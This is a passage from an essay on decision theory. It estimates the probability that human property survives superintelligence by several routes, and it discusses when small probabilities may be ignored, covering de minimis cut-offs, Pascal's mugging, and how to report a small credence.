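| Taxes, fines and contracts leave people at least half of their holdings | 50% |
| All four | 3% |

Multiplying every estimate by 1.5 raises the result to 15%, and dividing each by 1.5 lowers it to 0.6%. The story about the share register is a separate way for institutions to protect property, because the directors take control and replace the old law with their own division. Adding 1% for it, the low end of the commenter's range, brings the institutional route to about 4%, assuming the directors would also let people keep their homes and savings.

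Adding up the routes can overstate the total, because two of them can happen at once. AIs might leave human property alone because their developers trained them to obey the law, and also because robbing people would alarm other AIs. A sum counts that future twice. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the routes, the total lies between the probability of the likeliest route and the sum of them all:

$$\max_i P(R_i) \;\le\; P(X) \;\le\; \sum_i P(R_i)$$

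The table uses the average of about 4% for self-interest and 1% for routes nobody has thought of. For morality, one column uses the commenter's figure and the other uses the 1 in 1,250 that came from multiplying the probabilities of four claims.

| Route | Morality at one in a million | Morality at 1 in 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.0001% | 0.08% |
| Self-interest | 4% | 4% |
| Institutions | 4% | 4% |
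| Other | 1% | 1% |
| Sum | 9.0001% | 9.08% |

The total is therefore between 4% and about 9%. The overlap between self-interest and institutions is probably large, since both are more likely if change is gradual, so 6 or 7% seems a fair guess.

The two columns differ by only 0.08 of a percentage point. Raising the weight on the most favourable estimates for self-interest from 10% to 10.25%, and lowering the weight on the most sceptical ones to match, would add about as much, and nobody could say which weight is right.

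## When an outcome may be ignored

It matters whether the moral route has a probability of one in a million or 1 in 1,250 only if somebody would act differently, and working it out takes time. I. J. Good, the statistician who let probabilities change through thought alone, distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type 1 is the usual ideal, in which a person makes the best possible decision as if thinking took no time or effort. Type 2 takes that time and effort into account, so a rational person may stop thinking early. A chess player with two minutes left on the clock should play a good move instead of looking for the best one.

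### When a more exact number is worth having

Suppose a precaution costs *c* and would prevent a loss *L* that has a probability *p*. It is worth taking when the expected loss is larger than the cost:

$$pL > c \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If the precaution costs $1,000 and the loss would be $10 million, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10,000 and the precaution is a bargain. At one in a million, the expected loss is $10 and the precaution is a waste of money. But if the precaution cost $500,000, the threshold would be 5%, and both probabilities would be far too low to justify it. (A precaution that works only half the time has to clear twice the threshold.)

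The same numbers can be used to calculate how much a better estimate is worth. Suppose someone thinks that studying the question properly is equally likely to lead them to a probability of 1 in 1,000 or one in a million. For now their probability is the average, about 1 in 2,000, so they would buy the $1,000 precaution. If they studied the question and arrived at one in a million, they would skip the precaution and be $990 better off on average. There is an even chance of that, so the study is worth up to $495. For the $500,000 precaution, the study is worth nothing, because they would refuse to pay at either probability.

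People don't have to do these sums before every choice. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* explains that the principle of maximising expected utility, choosing the act with the best probability-weighted average result, is a standard for judging acts and doesn't require anyone to calculate. Someone out for a walk could at any moment add 181 to 457 or hum the national anthem, and would not get far if they compared all their options first.

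The commenter's "can't be bothered" passes Good's test, because next to the 1 or 2% for the institutional route, it made no difference to the thread whether the moral route got 0.1% or 0.0001%. But stopping early is a reason to give a vague estimate, such as "well under 1%", rather than one in a million. The vague estimate would have taken no more effort and claimed much less.

### Fixed cut-offs

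Some people have proposed ignoring every outcome below a fixed probability, whatever the costs and losses. The idea goes back to a puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli raised in 1713. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if this takes *n* tosses. The chance of that prize is 1 in 2ⁿ, so each possible value of *n* adds $1 to the average winnings. Since *n* has no upper limit, the average is infinite.

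A person who cared only about average winnings would pay any price to play, despite a 75% chance of winning $4 or less. Bernoulli's solution, quoted in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), was that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". If the player ignores everything below 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 values of *n* count, and the game is worth about $13.

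The difficulty is deciding where to put the cut-off. The table gives some proposals from Kosonen's thesis and from *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, a history of probability theory.

| Proposed by | Ignore anything below | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the chances of dying within a day at 47 and at 37 |
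| Borel, human scale | 1 in 10⁶ | The traffic death rate in Paris |
| Borel, terrestrial scale | 1 in 10¹⁵ | The human scale divided by roughly the number of people on Earth |
| Monton | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row |

In 1939 the French mathematician Émile Borel added a cosmic scale, on which any probability below 1 in 10⁵⁰ is negligible. The TalkOrigins Archive, a website about evolution and creationism, explains how Borel chose the human and terrestrial figures and stresses that his thresholds are not theorems.

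Borel also had a philosophical reason for cut-offs. In 1843 Antoine Augustin Cournot had argued that we can learn about the world from the mathematics of probability only if we treat events of vanishingly small probability as impossible. For example, a heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but nobody will ever see it happen. German critics replied that events with tiny probabilities can still occur.

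The commenter's figure of one in a million happens to be Borel's cut-off for human affairs. But Borel's rule applies only to outcomes already shown to be less likely than that, and the commenter had not shown this.

Regulators also use cut-offs, and call the risks below them *de minimis*. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, lists several, including the lifetime cancer risk of one in a million that American agencies often apply, and the 100-year flood. These cut-offs allow very different levels of risk. If all 340 million Americans faced a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, about 340 would be expected to get cancer from it, while a house that a 100-year flood would reach has a 26% chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage. Good's point about the effort of thinking also applies to governments. Adler argues that only the limits on officials' time and reasoning could justify such cut-offs, and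 that it isn't clear which cut-offs even these limits justify.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton makes the stronger claim that people should treat very small probabilities as zero when they make decisions, however much is at stake, and not merely to save time. Otherwise they can keep giving up what they have for tiny chances of enormous prizes, and probably end up needlessly "poor and on death's door".

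### Small risks that add up

The most serious objection to cut-offs is that many negligible risks can add up to a large one. Suppose 50,000 districts each face a 1 in 10,000 chance that a new chemical will kill somebody, and each ignores it. The chance of at least one death is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{50{,}000} \approx 99.3\%$$

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that a rule that lets people ignore a nearly certain death in this way can't be right. Kosonen gives the example of a man who fires into the air at a crowded celebration. The bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person but quite likely to hit someone. In another of her examples, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

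The probabilities of different routes to an outcome add up in the same way. A person with a cut-off of 5% would ignore every route by which human property might survive superintelligence, since self-interest and institutions get only about 4% each. They would conclude that property can't survive, although the combined probability of 6 or 7% is above their cut-off.

Lundgren and Stefánsson object to the obvious fix, which is to apply the cut-off to the total. They argue that a regulator would then have to judge each new chemical together with all the others people will be exposed to, including ones nobody has invented yet. This may be impossible, and it would certainly use up the time the cut-off was supposed to save.

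The result also depends on how finely people divide the possibilities. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. If the largest prize is $2 million, the average payout is about $1 million and the worst result is a loss of $1, so anyone should play. Yet each result has a probability of about 1 in 2 million, so a person with Borel's cut-off would ignore them all. They could group the results into "win something" and "win nothing", but then their decision depends on how they describe the game. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) adds that people with a cut-off stop caring about the difference between a small risk and a much smaller one.

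Ignoring a very small risk can lead to plainly bad choices. In an example from Lundgren and Stefánsson, a risk analyst compares two otherwise identical paints for a playground, one of which very slightly raises the risk of cancer. An analyst who ignores the extra risk has to rank the paints equally.

A defender of cut-offs could use the ignored outcomes to break ties, which would settle the matter of the paint. Kosonen shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the cut-off is 3%, and two lotteries pay as follows in four possible cases:

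| | Case 1 (49%) | Case 2 (1%) | Case 3 (1%) | Case 4 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Lottery B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The chance of winning $100 is 1% in A and 2% in B, so a person with this cut-off ignores that prize in both. Without it, A is a 50 in 99 chance of $10, worth $5.05, and B is a 49 in 98 chance of $10, worth $5.00. These values are not tied, so no tie-breaker applies, and the person chooses A even though B never pays less and sometimes pays $90 more.

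Some more complicated cut-off rules avoid this result, but Kosonen finds that a series of trades can leave people who follow these rules paying for something they could have kept for free. She concludes that such problems make it doubtful that ignoring small probabilities is rational.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to give a very improbable outcome any definite probability, and that this can be a good reason to round it down to 0. The premise fits superintelligence well, but if the evidence can't distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in 1,000, it can't distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 0 either. Someone who can prevent a possible $10 million loss for $1,000 needs to know how high its probability might be.

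### Pascal's mugging

The threshold *c*/*L* avoids these problems, provided that *p* is the total probability of the loss. Its weakness is that it falls as the loss grows, so any probability above zero will exceed it if *L* is large enough.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turns this into a story. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, and promises to repay him many times over by magic. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise he makes. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. On average that is

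$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ quadrillion}}{10 \text{ quadrillion}} = 100 \text{ days}$$

in return for one, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

Pascal seems to go wrong when he gives the same probability to any promise, however generous. Earlier in the conversation, he gave the mugger perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing him 100 livres, but a much lower chance of bringing 20,000. If his credence fell at least as fast as the promised reward rose, no promise would be big enough to justify handing over his wallet. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) offers another solution, called "many muggers". Pascal can imagine other strangers who would reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet, much as a person can imagine that *not* dropping a pencil will destroy the world.

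These replies help with muggers, but the underlying problem is harder. Suppose a person can swap a sure benefit for a 99.9% chance of a vastly greater one, and can keep swapping, each time for a vastly greater benefit at 99.9% of the previous chance. Each swap looks sensible, but after about 13,800 of them the person has a one in a million chance of an enormous benefit and otherwise gets nothing. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call it timid to refuse an enormous improvement because of a tiny extra risk, and reckless to accept the final gamble. Anyone who wants to avoid both has to deny that a series of improvements makes things better overall.

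Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging in 2007, described the opposite danger in *Pascal's Muggle*. A person could guard against muggers with a "leverage penalty", which reduces the probability of any claim to be able to help a huge number of people in proportion to that number. Suppose a mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by a googol zeros, where a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). The person gives this a probability of one in a googolplex and refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The person still refuses, because overcoming such a low probability takes more than a googol bits of evidence, more than any brain could take in. If a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data, the person has to reject these too, because they imply that people alive today could affect a googolplex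 of future lives.

A probability of one in a googolplex is above 0, but no evidence that a human could receive would raise it noticeably. By contrast, 20 bits of evidence would bring a probability of one in a million to even odds. People who round one in a million down to 0 and stop paying attention, however, could make the Muggle's mistake without the mathematics. Yudkowsky ends up accepting a version of the penalty, based on a suggestion by Robin Hanson, because he can't find a better rule. Under it, a mugger deserves attention in proportion to the evidence he provides, regardless of how many lives he promises to save.

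A decision isn't a Pascal's mugging just because the possible loss is large. People wear seat belts on journeys where the chance of needing one is tiny. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing them is reasonable, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices at odds of one in a million. A probability of 1 in 1,250 is far above those at which these puzzles arise, so the ordinary comparison of costs and losses should work.

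### A saver and an adviser

Suppose a woman can spend $10,000 now or save it for a time after superintelligence, and the savings will be useful to her only if property survives. She doesn't care why it survives, so she should use the total probability of 6 or 7%. Saving makes sense if the money would then do her at least 15 times as much good as it would today. If she expects it to do twice as much good, she should spend it, and if she expects 100 times as much, she should save it. She needs a better estimate of the probability only if she expects between about 11 and 25 times as much good, the range that corresponds to totals between 9% and 4%. Even then, she should study self-interest and institutions rather than the moral route.

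(The total is only a rough guide for one saver, since a government could still tax her savings away and give them to somebody else.)

A government adviser might wonder whether to abandon plans to protect property by law, on the grounds that superintelligent AIs will discover morality and respect property anyway. The adviser needs the probability of the moral route alone, not the total, because about 4% of the total comes from institutions like the ones the adviser might abandon. The chance that morality won't protect property is 99.92% if the moral route has a probability of 1 in 1,250, and 99.9999% if it has a probability of one in a million. The adviser should keep the plans in either case, and so doesn't need to know which figure is right.

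The difference would matter if the adviser could instead spend $1 million on research that would bring benefits worth $10 billion if the moral route is real, and nothing otherwise. The research is worth funding if the probability is above 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 1,250 it is worth $8 million on average, and at one in a million it is worth $10,000. The two estimates, which differ by a factor of 800, lead to opposite decisions, so the adviser should put some work into finding out which is closer.

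### How to report a small credence

People who report a small credence seldom know what others will use it for, so the most useful thing they can give is an upper bound, a figure they are confident their credence would stay below if they worked it out properly. They should also give the reason for it and say what would change it. The commenter might have written: "If anyone builds a superintelligence, I'd put the chance under 1%, because the outcome would require the superintelligence to act on moral truths whatever its training, and those truths to protect existing property. I'd go higher if AIs trained to have arbitrary goals gave them up after studying ethics."

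The calculation for the moral route supports a bound of 1%, since changing any one of its four estimates within a reasonable range left the result below that. A reader whose threshold is 5% can stop there, but one whose threshold is 1 in 10,000 needs to look further. Upper bounds also help with small risks that add up. If five routes are each under 1%, their total is under 5%, whereas rounding each one down to 0 would give a total of 0. With a hundred routes, bounds of 1% would show only that the total is under 100%, so the reader would need tighter ones.

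The reason matters because two people can give the same number on very different evidence. Lundgren and Stefánsson compare a coin known to be fair with one that has either two heads or two tails, but we don't know which. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50% for both. If that toss lands heads, the chance of heads on the next is still 50% for the fair coin but 100% for the other. Similarly, one person may say "under 1%" after years of studying how AIs acquire goals, and another because a forum comment sounded convincing. A single good experiment should change the second person's estimate much more than the first's.

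Stating what evidence would change the credence is also the best protection against behaving like the Muggle. The evidence should be observable, such as the results of training experiments, and should include findings that would lower the credence as well as raise it. Someone who has written this down can safely stop thinking about the outcome until one of those findings appears.
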